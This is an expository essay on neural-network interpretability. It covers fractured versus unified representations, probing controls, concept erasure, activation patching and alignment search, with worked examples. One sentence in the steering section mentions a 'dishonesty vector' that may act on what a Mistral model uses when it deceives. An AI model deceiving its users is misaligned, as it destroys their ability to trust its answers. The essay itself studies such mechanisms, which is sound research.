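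The fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce both fracture and entanglement. The resulting errors should appear mainly where training data are sparse. A model with several partial versions of addition can do well where it has seen enough sums, but it has no general version to use elsewhere.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

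Kumar and colleagues base the hypothesis on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The finished picture contains the network's output for every possible input, so it is more like a language model's answers to every possible prompt than its answer to one. Each neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so we can view any neuron's output as a picture too.

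The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by randomly changing the weights of the networks behind the chosen pictures and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. They had no overall goal and mostly followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical somewhere between the 20th and 36th rounds, then came to look like a face, and only later like a skull.

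A single neuron can provide the symmetry. Some neurons in these networks compute

$$g(x) = 2e^{-x^2} - 1$$

which gives 0.56 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. If later neurons get their horizontal information only from this one, they treat the left and right sides identically, and the network needs only one description of an eye to draw two.

For the second network, the researchers first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same thing. They had tried gradient descent on the original, sparser design, but it got stuck in all three attempts. They then kept the layered design, replaced the weights with random values, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at every pixel. The trained network's skull looks the same as the evolved one's. An orderly solution was available to the trained network, since the rewritten network has the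 same design and is orderly.

The two networks look nothing alike inside. The evolved network has symmetrical patterns from its early layers onward, with different neurons for the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network is a patchwork of lopsided fragments and fine stripes that don't resemble a skull. Its left and right sides don't match in any of the 12 layers before the output.

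The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight sets how far the skull's mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight just distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, whereas a weight that resizes the apple in the trained network also alters its stem. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the rest.

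### What the skull can support

Since Kumar and colleagues judged the order in these networks mostly by eye, the first thing to ask is whether they looked along the right axes. Clear features can look muddled along the wrong ones, as they do in superposition. For any rotation $R$, a layer with weights $W$ and input $h$ satisfies

$$W h = (W R^\top)(R h)$$

so the same computation can be written along different axes, and it might look tidy along some of them.

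They replied first by redrawing the trained network along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. This looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network. Since that is only one of many possible rotations, they then changed weights in random directions instead of individually. Even then, the evolved network's skull stayed roughly symmetrical, while the trained network's still became disordered.

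I think they are largely right about symmetry. Adding two symmetrical pictures gives another symmetrical picture, so a layer that held only symmetrical features would look symmetrical along any axes. The lopsided neurons therefore show that the trained network carries lopsided features, although it may also carry symmetrical ones. The objection is stronger for the separate control of the mouth or the stem, which does depend on the axes. A random direction mixes many weights, so it could easily miss an arrangement that is tidy along particular directions.

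Another objection is that people shaped the evolved network. Visitors saw only the pictures, but a picture is more fun to breed if its offspring are recognisable variations on it. Visitors may therefore have selected networks in which small random changes have sensible effects, which is almost exactly what the weight test measures. That makes the test a poor comparison of evolution with gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues don't present it as one, and they use the evolved network only to show that an orderly solution exists. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with the goal of reproducing Picbreeder images and got networks much more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target may cause more of the disorder than the training algorithm does.

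They also repeated the training with ReLU, a more standard type of neuron, and found similar disorder. But the networks remain tiny, and it bothers me more that each one learned only a single picture. A network that only draws one skull gains nothing by learning that skulls are symmetrical. A language model meets the same concept in a huge number of texts, where one reusable version might be much more efficient than thousands of special cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on. At some point it might switch to a unified representation, or it might just accumulate more fragments. Until someone runs that experiment, the skull shows that perfect output *can* hide a disorganised representation, but not that this happens in language models.

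### Why better answers don't settle it

The original evidence from language models was a counting mistake by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. When asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for stationery and for animals. That is possible, but it could also have used a single adding procedure that received the wrong numbers from an earlier step when the question was about animals. Three trials of each question aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

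GPT-4 answers both questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues admit that behavioural signs of fracture become subtle or disappear as models grow. They suggest that the model may have merged its separate procedures into one, or may have been trained so extensively that each separate procedure now works, just as the trained network draws every pixel of the skull correctly. They expect the remaining failures to appear in areas that few people have written about, such as new research.

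The second explanation creates a problem for the hypothesis, because if mistakes count as evidence of fracture but their absence doesn't count against it, no set of correct answers could refute the hypothesis. Superposition gave the opposing view a similar way to explain away contrary evidence. (Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is a likely consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry.) Both sides therefore need evidence from inside language models, and the most direct question is whether a model stores one concept once or many times.

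### Whether a model stores a fact once or many times

A database has one entry for the capital of France, no matter how someone asks for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models work this way. They used 230 facts of five kinds, including capitals, official languages and musicians' instruments. They asked for each fact in six formats, among them an open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. They used ten phrasings of each format.

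Their first test followed the facts through training. Suppose a model can first answer an open question about France's capital at checkpoint 20, and first becomes competent at multiple-choice questions in general at checkpoint 30. If both formats draw on one stored fact, the model should be able to answer the multiple-choice question about France by checkpoint 30. In general, if $E(f,t)$ is the checkpoint at which fact $f$ becomes available in format $t$, a single store predicts

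$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{any other format}),\ E(t)\big)$$

where $E(t)$ is the checkpoint at which the model becomes competent at the format.

They checked this at 105 public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Of 1,031 combinations of a fact and a format, 47.9% missed the predicted deadline. The figure for the 32-billion-parameter version was 50.3%. A stricter standard for when a fact counts as available lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5%, though fewer combinations then qualified for the test.

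These figures probably overstate the separation. A model counted as competent at a format once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. At that stage it may still be bad at multiple choice, and could miss a question about France for that reason alone, even if it stores the fact only once. Facts the model learned in formats where it must produce the answer carried over to most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts learned in formats where it only has to recognise the answer. Students who can pick the right option but can't recall it unprompted show the same difference, and we don't conclude from this that they store the fact twice.

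The second test looked for the parts of the model involved. For each combination of fact and format, the researchers trained a mask, which is a list of on/off switches for the model's attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The mask had to pick out a small set of components that met three conditions:

- Switching them off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Their recorded activations restore the answer when the researchers insert them into a prompt where placeholders such as "xx" have replaced "France".
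- Neither operation has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

The researchers found such sets in all four models they tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, while everything else changed by at most 8%. Inserting the recorded activations restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured these effects on phrasings they had not used to train the masks, so the sets aren't tied to particular wordings.

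They then let a model reason in writing before it answered. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own set cut accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers but by only 12% to 30% for reasoned ones. Switching off the most damaging set from a *different* format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11% to 31% for reasoned ones. This makes sense if the model retrieves a fact in more than one way when it reasons in writing, such as by stating it as a sentence before choosing an option.

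The masks show that format-specific components exist, but I don't think they show that the model stores several copies of the fact. The model could store the fact once and retrieve it through separate components for each format. Disabling one format's components would then block that format and leave the others unaffected, which is what the masks do. Components that only pass the fact along would also satisfy the second condition. The third condition penalises any mask that affects other formats, so the search would steer away from a shared store if there were one. Elhelo and colleagues say they haven't measured how many sets of components encode a fact and leave that for future work.

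### One German word with several grammatical jobs

German grammar offers a test in which the correct rule is known. The word for "the" depends on a noun's gender and on its case, which is its role in the sentence. The singular forms are these:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

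A speaker who follows the rule works out the gender and case, then picks the article. Since *der* is used for three combinations of gender and case, a model might instead have learned which words tend to go with *der*, without separating its different uses.

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, investigated this in six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They masked the articles in Wikipedia sentences and computed how each model's weights would have to change for it to prefer a different article. From many such computations, they learned one update for each swap between two cells. For example, one update swaps *der* and *die* between masculine and feminine nouns in the nominative. If the model represents the cells separately, this update should not affect feminine nouns in the dative, even though they also take *der*.

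Updates for one combination of gender and case often changed the articles in unrelated combinations, and different updates most strongly affected many of the same neurons. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than abstract rules.

In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this is closer to entanglement than to fracture, because grammatical roles that should be separate share mechanisms. But some sharing would occur even in a model that follows the rule, because it must still produce the word *der* after working out gender and case, and an update that acts on this last step will affect every use of the word. Part of the spillover may also come from the method, which trained each update to give no signal for examples from other cells but did not train it to leave the model's answers there unchanged. A stronger test would change the model's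 internal marker for gender and check whether the articles, adjectives and pronouns that depend on it all change together.

### Structure that formats share

*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) tested whether probes trained to identify reasoning patterns in one format could identify them in another. It used 18 patterns, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", with three examples of each written in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. Accuracy on the new format was 33% for GPT-2 XL and between 53% and 60% for four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from numbers or names that appear in several versions of the same example, but it would be hard to explain if the formats had nothing in common inside the model.

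To isolate what they share, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each reasoning pattern over all its forms, which cancels most of the differences between forms. They then took the ten directions along which the 18 averages differ most. If the rows of $B$ are these directions, one can replace just this part of an activation with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{target}} + B^\top B\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

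The source might be the English version of an example and the target its mathematical version. Everything else in the activation comes from the target. The measure was how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same after the swap.

| Part of the activation replaced | Top ten tokens that stay the same |
|---|---|
| The ten shared directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
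| All directions | 44–56% |
| Ten random directions | about 99% |

Yuan and Su take the first row as evidence that the ten directions carry reasoning content that fits into any form. The last row weakens that claim, because random directions score highest. Source and target express the same reasoning, so a perfect transfer would leave the tokens unchanged, but so would a swap that does nothing, and swapping random directions does almost nothing. Yuan and Su did show that the ten directions have some effect, since removing them alters the output, but in every model it alters the output less than removing five directions that distinguish the forms. A swap between two different reasoning patterns would be much more informative. If the model then completed the Python code with the conclusion of the English argument, the shared directions would have transferred the content.

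Yuan and Su themselves report that the similarities between activations follow the form of the text much more closely than the reasoning pattern. Replacing a whole activation preserved 65% to 73% of the top tokens from English to mathematics, but only 27% to 50% from English to Chinese and 16% to 22% from English to code. Yuan and Su suggest that models separate statements of what is true from instructions for computing it, but this doesn't explain the result for Chinese, since Chinese prose is no more a set of instructions than English prose is. Part of the gap may arise because the model has to continue a Chinese text in Chinese and a program in Python.

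### How a representation can be both shared and specific

Grammatical classes give us a way to measure how much of a representation is shared. The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb. A model could represent "walk" as a verb by adding what it knows about "walk" to what it knows about verbs, or it could have something extra for that particular combination. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separate these by averaging a model's activations for word $i$ in class $c$ and writing the result as

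$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ belongs to the word, $\beta$ belongs to the class, and $\gamma$ is whatever remains.

In an invented case with one number per activation, "walk" averages 1 as a noun and 5 as a verb, while "dance" averages 3 as a noun and 5 as a verb. The overall average is 3.5. "Walk" averages 0.5 below that and verbs average 1.5 above it, so adding the parts predicts 3.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 5, which leaves $\gamma = 0.5$.

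They found such a remainder consistently in six pretrained transformers, and it grew from layer to layer. It also contained information about the class that the shared class component lacked. A probe for verbs could therefore find a real, general direction and still miss part of how the model represents a particular verb.

A model can have a remainder even if it has learned the general rule. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages whose structure they controlled. In some of these languages, the effects of a word and its class simply added together, with no extra effect for any particular combination. Networks with ReLU neurons still developed a remainder. Its median size was only about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks, but it was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks can't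 develop a remainder, so nonlinear processing can create a trace of item-specific structure even in a model that has learned a regular pattern well.

That matters for the study of facts, because Elhelo and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis. They tried to write the log-probability of a correct answer as one term for the fact plus one for the format, and found that the remainder explained a substantial share of the variance, 23%, in the finished OLMo model. But a log-probability can't rise above zero, so once a model is nearly certain of a fact in one format, it has little room to improve there, while it can still improve in others. This ceiling alone creates a remainder, even if the model stores the fact only once. The analysis rules out the view that format has no influence on how well a model recalls a particular fact, but few people would defend that view.

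### A number for fragmentation

Most of these studies report different quantities, so it is hard to say whether one concept is more fractured than another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* offers a score that could allow that comparison. The paper tests whether an image model represents the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. It calls each group a regime.

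Within each regime, they paired images of two with the most similar images of three and subtracted one activation from the other. The average of these differences is the regime's direction for "one more". They then checked how well the direction from one regime matched the differences in another, using the average cosine

$$\mathrm{DC}(r,r') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta_k^{r'},\ \hat v^{\,r}\big)$$

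where $\hat v^{\,r}$ is the direction from regime $r$ and $\Delta_k^{r'}$ is the $k$-th difference in regime $r'$. A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with random pairs of images. With $m$ regimes there are $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, and the fragmentation score is

$$\mathrm{Frag} = \frac{\text{number of pairs that do not significantly beat the baseline}}{m(m-1)}$$

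A score of 0 means that the direction carries over between all regimes, and 1 means that it never does.

A vision transformer trained to classify images failed on 8 of the 12 pairs for the change from two to three, a score of 0.67. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scored 0. For the change from clean to dirty, across carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms, the vision transformer scored 0.92 and CLIP scored 0.08. Over 46 models and ten concepts, a direction was detectable within 99.1% of the regimes but carried over to another regime in only 52.2% of cases. Someone who tested a single regime would therefore have found a clear concept nearly every time.

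Many models have several separate directions for what we would call one concept, as Kumar and colleagues would expect. But in models where the directions were stronger within each regime, they also tended to carry over better to the others, which fits the idea that concepts become more unified as models improve.

The score was designed for the final layer of vision models, but adapting it to text would be fairly easy. Exact pairs are also easier to get in text, because one can write "three pencils" and "four pencils" instead of searching for similar images. The regimes could be English words, French words, Roman numerals and Python lists with three or four items. They shouldn't share the tokens for the numbers, or the directions might match only because the same token appears in both. One would then compute the score at each layer and check whether it drops in the middle layers, since the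 early ones will probably look fragmented because they are close to the input tokens.

Reporting the cosines as well as the score would be important because the score depends on statistical significance, so a larger sample can lower it without any change in the model. In the image classifier above, a cosine of just 0.04 between dots and fingers counted as a success. And a low score would show only that the directions are similar, not that the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

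### The result that would decide it

Elhelo and colleagues searched for components that affect a fact in one format and no other. Reversing that search could help show whether a model has one mechanism or several. One would look for the smallest set of components whose removal stops the model from naming Paris as the capital of France in all six formats. Removing the set would have to leave other facts about France intact, since otherwise it might just stop the model from recognising the country. With the set removed, one would then ask for the capital in a seventh format not used in the search, such as a crossword clue or a line of code.

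If a small set of components removes the fact from all six formats and from the seventh, the model has a shared store, and the format-specific components are routes to it. If the smallest set that works is about as large as the six separate sets combined, and the model still answers in the seventh format, it has several copies. Researchers would have to repeat this test for many facts that the model gets right in every format, because the two views disagree about those cases. Comparing small and large models would then test Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that fracture persists after its outward signs have gone. If larger models need fewer and fewer components outside the shared store, the optimists are right about scale, at least for facts like these. If the number of separate copies stays the same while the answers improve, larger models are producing correct answers from fractured representations,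 as the trained network did with the skull.

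## The view that probes and interventions cannot yet settle the matter

The evidence on both sides, for clear concepts and for disorganised ones, comes from probes, swaps and steering. A third group of researchers distrusts these tools whichever side the results favour, because someone has to fit the probe or choose the direction, and doing so can create apparent order that the model does not use.

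A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built one that takes a number $x$ and returns the same number. Its hidden activation is $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

| Unit | Value for input $x$ | Can a probe read $x$ from it? | Change in output if we add 1 to it |
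|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | yes | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | no | 2 |
| $h_3$ | $x$ | yes | 1 |

A probe on $h_1$ would recover the number perfectly, although the output does not depend on $h_1$. Adding to $h_2$ changes the output more than adding to $h_3$ does, although $h_2$ is zero for every input and so carries no information. Only $h_3$ both encodes the number and transmits it to the output. We can see this from the weights in this example, but nobody knows in advance how a language model's components are connected, so a researcher with an excellent probe may have found information that, like $h_1$, does not affect the output.

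### What a probe can learn by itself

The earlier mammal probe had only two labels, yes and no. With any number of labels, a linear probe turns the activation $h$ of each example into a probability for every label,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $A$ has one row of weights per label and $b$ one number per label. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$ as small as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples held back from training.

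High probe accuracy can mislead because the probe may have learned the task by itself, detected a property that merely accompanies the concept, or found information that later layers ignore.

Suppose a model has no concept of mammals, but its activation at each word identifies that word. A probe with enough capacity can memorise the answer "yes" for "dog", "cow" and "bat" and "no" for "trout" and "wasp". It will then classify those animals correctly in new sentences, even though the category is in the probe and not in the model.

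Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. A coin toss might put "dog" and "trout" on one side and "cow" and "wasp" on the other. No model should have a concept that covers dogs and trout but not cows, so the probe has to memorise the labels word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

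$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 test sentences contain an animal that also appeared in the probe's training sentences. A probe that has memorised the label of every training animal gets those 900 control labels right and guesses about half of the other 100 correctly, so the ceiling on the control task is about 95%. A linear probe scores 96% on mammals and 65% on the control task, a selectivity of 31 points. A probe with a hidden layer scores slightly higher on mammals, at 97%, but it scores 94% on the control task, a selectivity of 3 points. That control score is almost at the ceiling, so the larger probe could have memorised the animals.

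Hewitt and Liang got similar results when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

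That explanation also reveals a weakness in the measure. The control labels are random, but each word always gets the same label, and the activation contains the word. A high control score may therefore come from an activation that makes words easy to tell apart, as well as from a probe that can memorize many labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

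For a concept like "mammal", a simpler precaution is to test the probe on animals that were not in its training data, where a memorised list wouldn't help. But the probe may still have learned to detect whether an animal has fur or is common on farms. Such a probe would also be highly selective, because random labels break the link with these properties as thoroughly as the link with mammals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore overstates what selectivity shows when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

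Ruling out a correlated property requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but breaks every other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position alone as the explanation. Each other possible explanation would need its own control, and researchers can only design controls for explanations they have thought of.

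### Erasing a concept

Controls on the probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by removing the information and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

They first train a linear probe for the property. If its weights are $w$, they remove that direction from every activation:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

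Then they train a new probe on what is left of the activations, remove its direction as well, and repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The model finishes its prediction from the edited activations.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words. Removing anything from an activation can do harm, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions.

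| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Word prediction before | After erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
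| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently uses parts of speech to predict words. The start of a phrase looks like an $h_1$, since a probe can detect it accurately but erasing it does no damage. The last row shows little about grammatical relations in particular, because a BERT activation has only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them severely damages the model.

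The erased directions may also have carried information correlated with the property. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the final step. This fully restored accuracy for parts of speech but brought it to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

The result for phrases may depend on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, and erasing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for erasing random directions. These small effects suggest that the model makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to predict a hidden word.

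A finding of "not used" also applies only to the layer tested, and the model may have used the information earlier. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so after erasing a concept in a middle layer, later non-linear steps might recover the concept from what remains.

### Crispness in four numbers

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, turn most of the definition of "crisp" into measurements. They take a concept $Y$, such as gender, and a subspace $S$, the set of directions that supposedly represents it. They also take a second concept $Y'$, such as profession. Write $S^c$ for what is left of the activation once $S$ is gone. Four probes then give

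$$\text{retention} = \mathrm{acc}(Y \mid S), \qquad \text{leakage} = \mathrm{acc}(Y \mid S^c)$$

$$\text{purity} = \mathrm{err}(Y' \mid S), \qquad \text{interference} = \mathrm{err}(Y' \mid S^c)$$

where acc is a probe's accuracy and err its error rate. Retention should be high and leakage low, since gender should be readable inside the subspace and nowhere else. Purity should be high, because a probe that looks only at the gender directions should fail to predict professions. Interference should be low, because removing gender shouldn't damage the information about professions.

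They tested BERT on short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. One set of subspaces came from the weights of an ordinary linear probe, and the other came from LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. The "ideal" rows give the limits set by probing the whole activation and by always guessing the most common label. All values are percentages.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
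|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, linear probe | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, linear probe | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The first row should worry anyone who has found a direction with a probe. The probe's subspace predicts gender almost perfectly, but after that subspace is removed, a new probe predicts gender almost as well from the rest of the representation.

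An invented case with two entries per activation shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be 1 for biographies of women and −1 for those of men, let $n$ be an unrelated quantity that is either 0.4 or −0.4, and let the activation be $(g + n,\ n)$. The best probe has direction $(1, -1)$, so it subtracts the second entry from the first and gets exactly $g$. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two entries, $g + 2n$. Since $2n$ is either 0.8 or −0.8, the sign of the sum always matches the sign of $g$ and gives the gender. LEACE also reads gender as the first entry minus the second, but it subtracts the result along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which gender moves the activation. That leaves $(n, n)$, from which nobody can recover gender.

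The direction a probe uses to detect a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Studies that compare concepts by the angles between their probes may therefore be measuring a property of the probes rather than of the concepts. Naowarat and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from one high-retention subspace may not hold for another.

The profession rows show overlap with gender. A probe can predict gender with 73.4% accuracy from LEACE's profession directions, and removing those directions raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Some of this overlap would occur even in a perfectly accurate model, because some professions employ far more women than others. The gender rows show hardly any overlap with profession, but a single line has little room to distinguish 28 professions, so that test is easy to pass.

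Scores can also fall when a subspace is tested on cases that weren't used to estimate it. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Retention was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the whole activation. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 people raised retention to 60.9%, and widening it from 40 to 500 dimensions raised retention to 77.4%. But the wider subspace also captured speech sounds, and its purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2%. A mammal subspace estimated from farm animals could likewise score lower on whales.

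### Patching, steering and alignment search

Activation patching is a more direct test than erasure of whether a model uses a concept, because it replaces the concept's value instead of deleting it. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the recorded activation at that component. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

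One can also patch a single direction. If $v$ has length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Along $v$, the activation now has the Eiffel Tower's value. In every perpendicular direction it keeps the Colosseum's.

Steering needs no second prompt at the time of the edit. Its vector $v$ is often the average activation for examples with a property minus the average for examples without it, and a factor $\alpha$ sets the strength:

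$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers then compare the output for several values of $\alpha$, including zero and negative ones, and for random vectors of the same length. The random vectors matter because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the model.

Successful steering shows that later layers *can* respond to a direction, but not that they normally do. In the three-unit network, $h_2$ is always zero without intervention, yet it steers better than $h_3$. Golechha and Dao's dishonesty vector may have acted on something Mistral uses when it deceives, or on a direction that, like $h_2$, is normally inactive.

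Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to patch and tests a whole hypothesis about how the model works. For example, the sentence "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a sandwich to" should continue with "Anna". One hypothesis is that the model records whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. The search looks for the variable that represents this position.

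The search works on pairs of sentences. In the second sentence, "When Cara and Dan went to the park, Cara gave a sandwich to", the repeated name came first. If the Anna sentence took over that value, the hypothetical procedure would answer with the second name, "Ben". The search multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ entries of the Anna activation with those of the Cara activation, and rotates the result back:

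$$h' = R^\top \begin{pmatrix} (R\,h_{\text{Cara}})_{1..k} \\ (R\,h_{\text{Anna}})_{k+1..d} \end{pmatrix}$$

The model continues from $h'$. Training adjusts $R$, and leaves the model alone, until the model answers "Ben" here and gives the predicted answer for as many other pairs as possible. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model's answer matches the prediction:

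$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{model's answer}_i = \text{predicted answer}_i\big]$$

A score of 100% means that the procedure correctly predicts what the model does under every swap tested. Because the method combines reading and intervening, one might hope it would find only units like $h_3$.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

That hope fails even in the network with three units. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. $h_3$ still holds 1, even though the patch seems to have replaced the stored number. The activation along this direction varies with the input only because of $h_1$, which the output ignores, and patching it changes the output only through $h_2$, which stays at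 0 in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small with sentences about who gave what to whom. They measured how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference is gone. They used alignment search to find one direction in the feed-forward network of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer.

| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
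|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes every test. The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and replacing the layer's entire activation makes the model slightly *more* confident in the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a more powerful direction after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers. Patching can make a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome through the same mechanism. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

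Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the middle test to $h_3$, which everyone agrees is the correct unit. Removing the part that the output weights ignore shrinks the direction of $h_3$ from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. The correct unit therefore loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. (Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the labels in the small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles.) Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find, not as illusions.

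They also point out that the feed-forward direction flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. They would call 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

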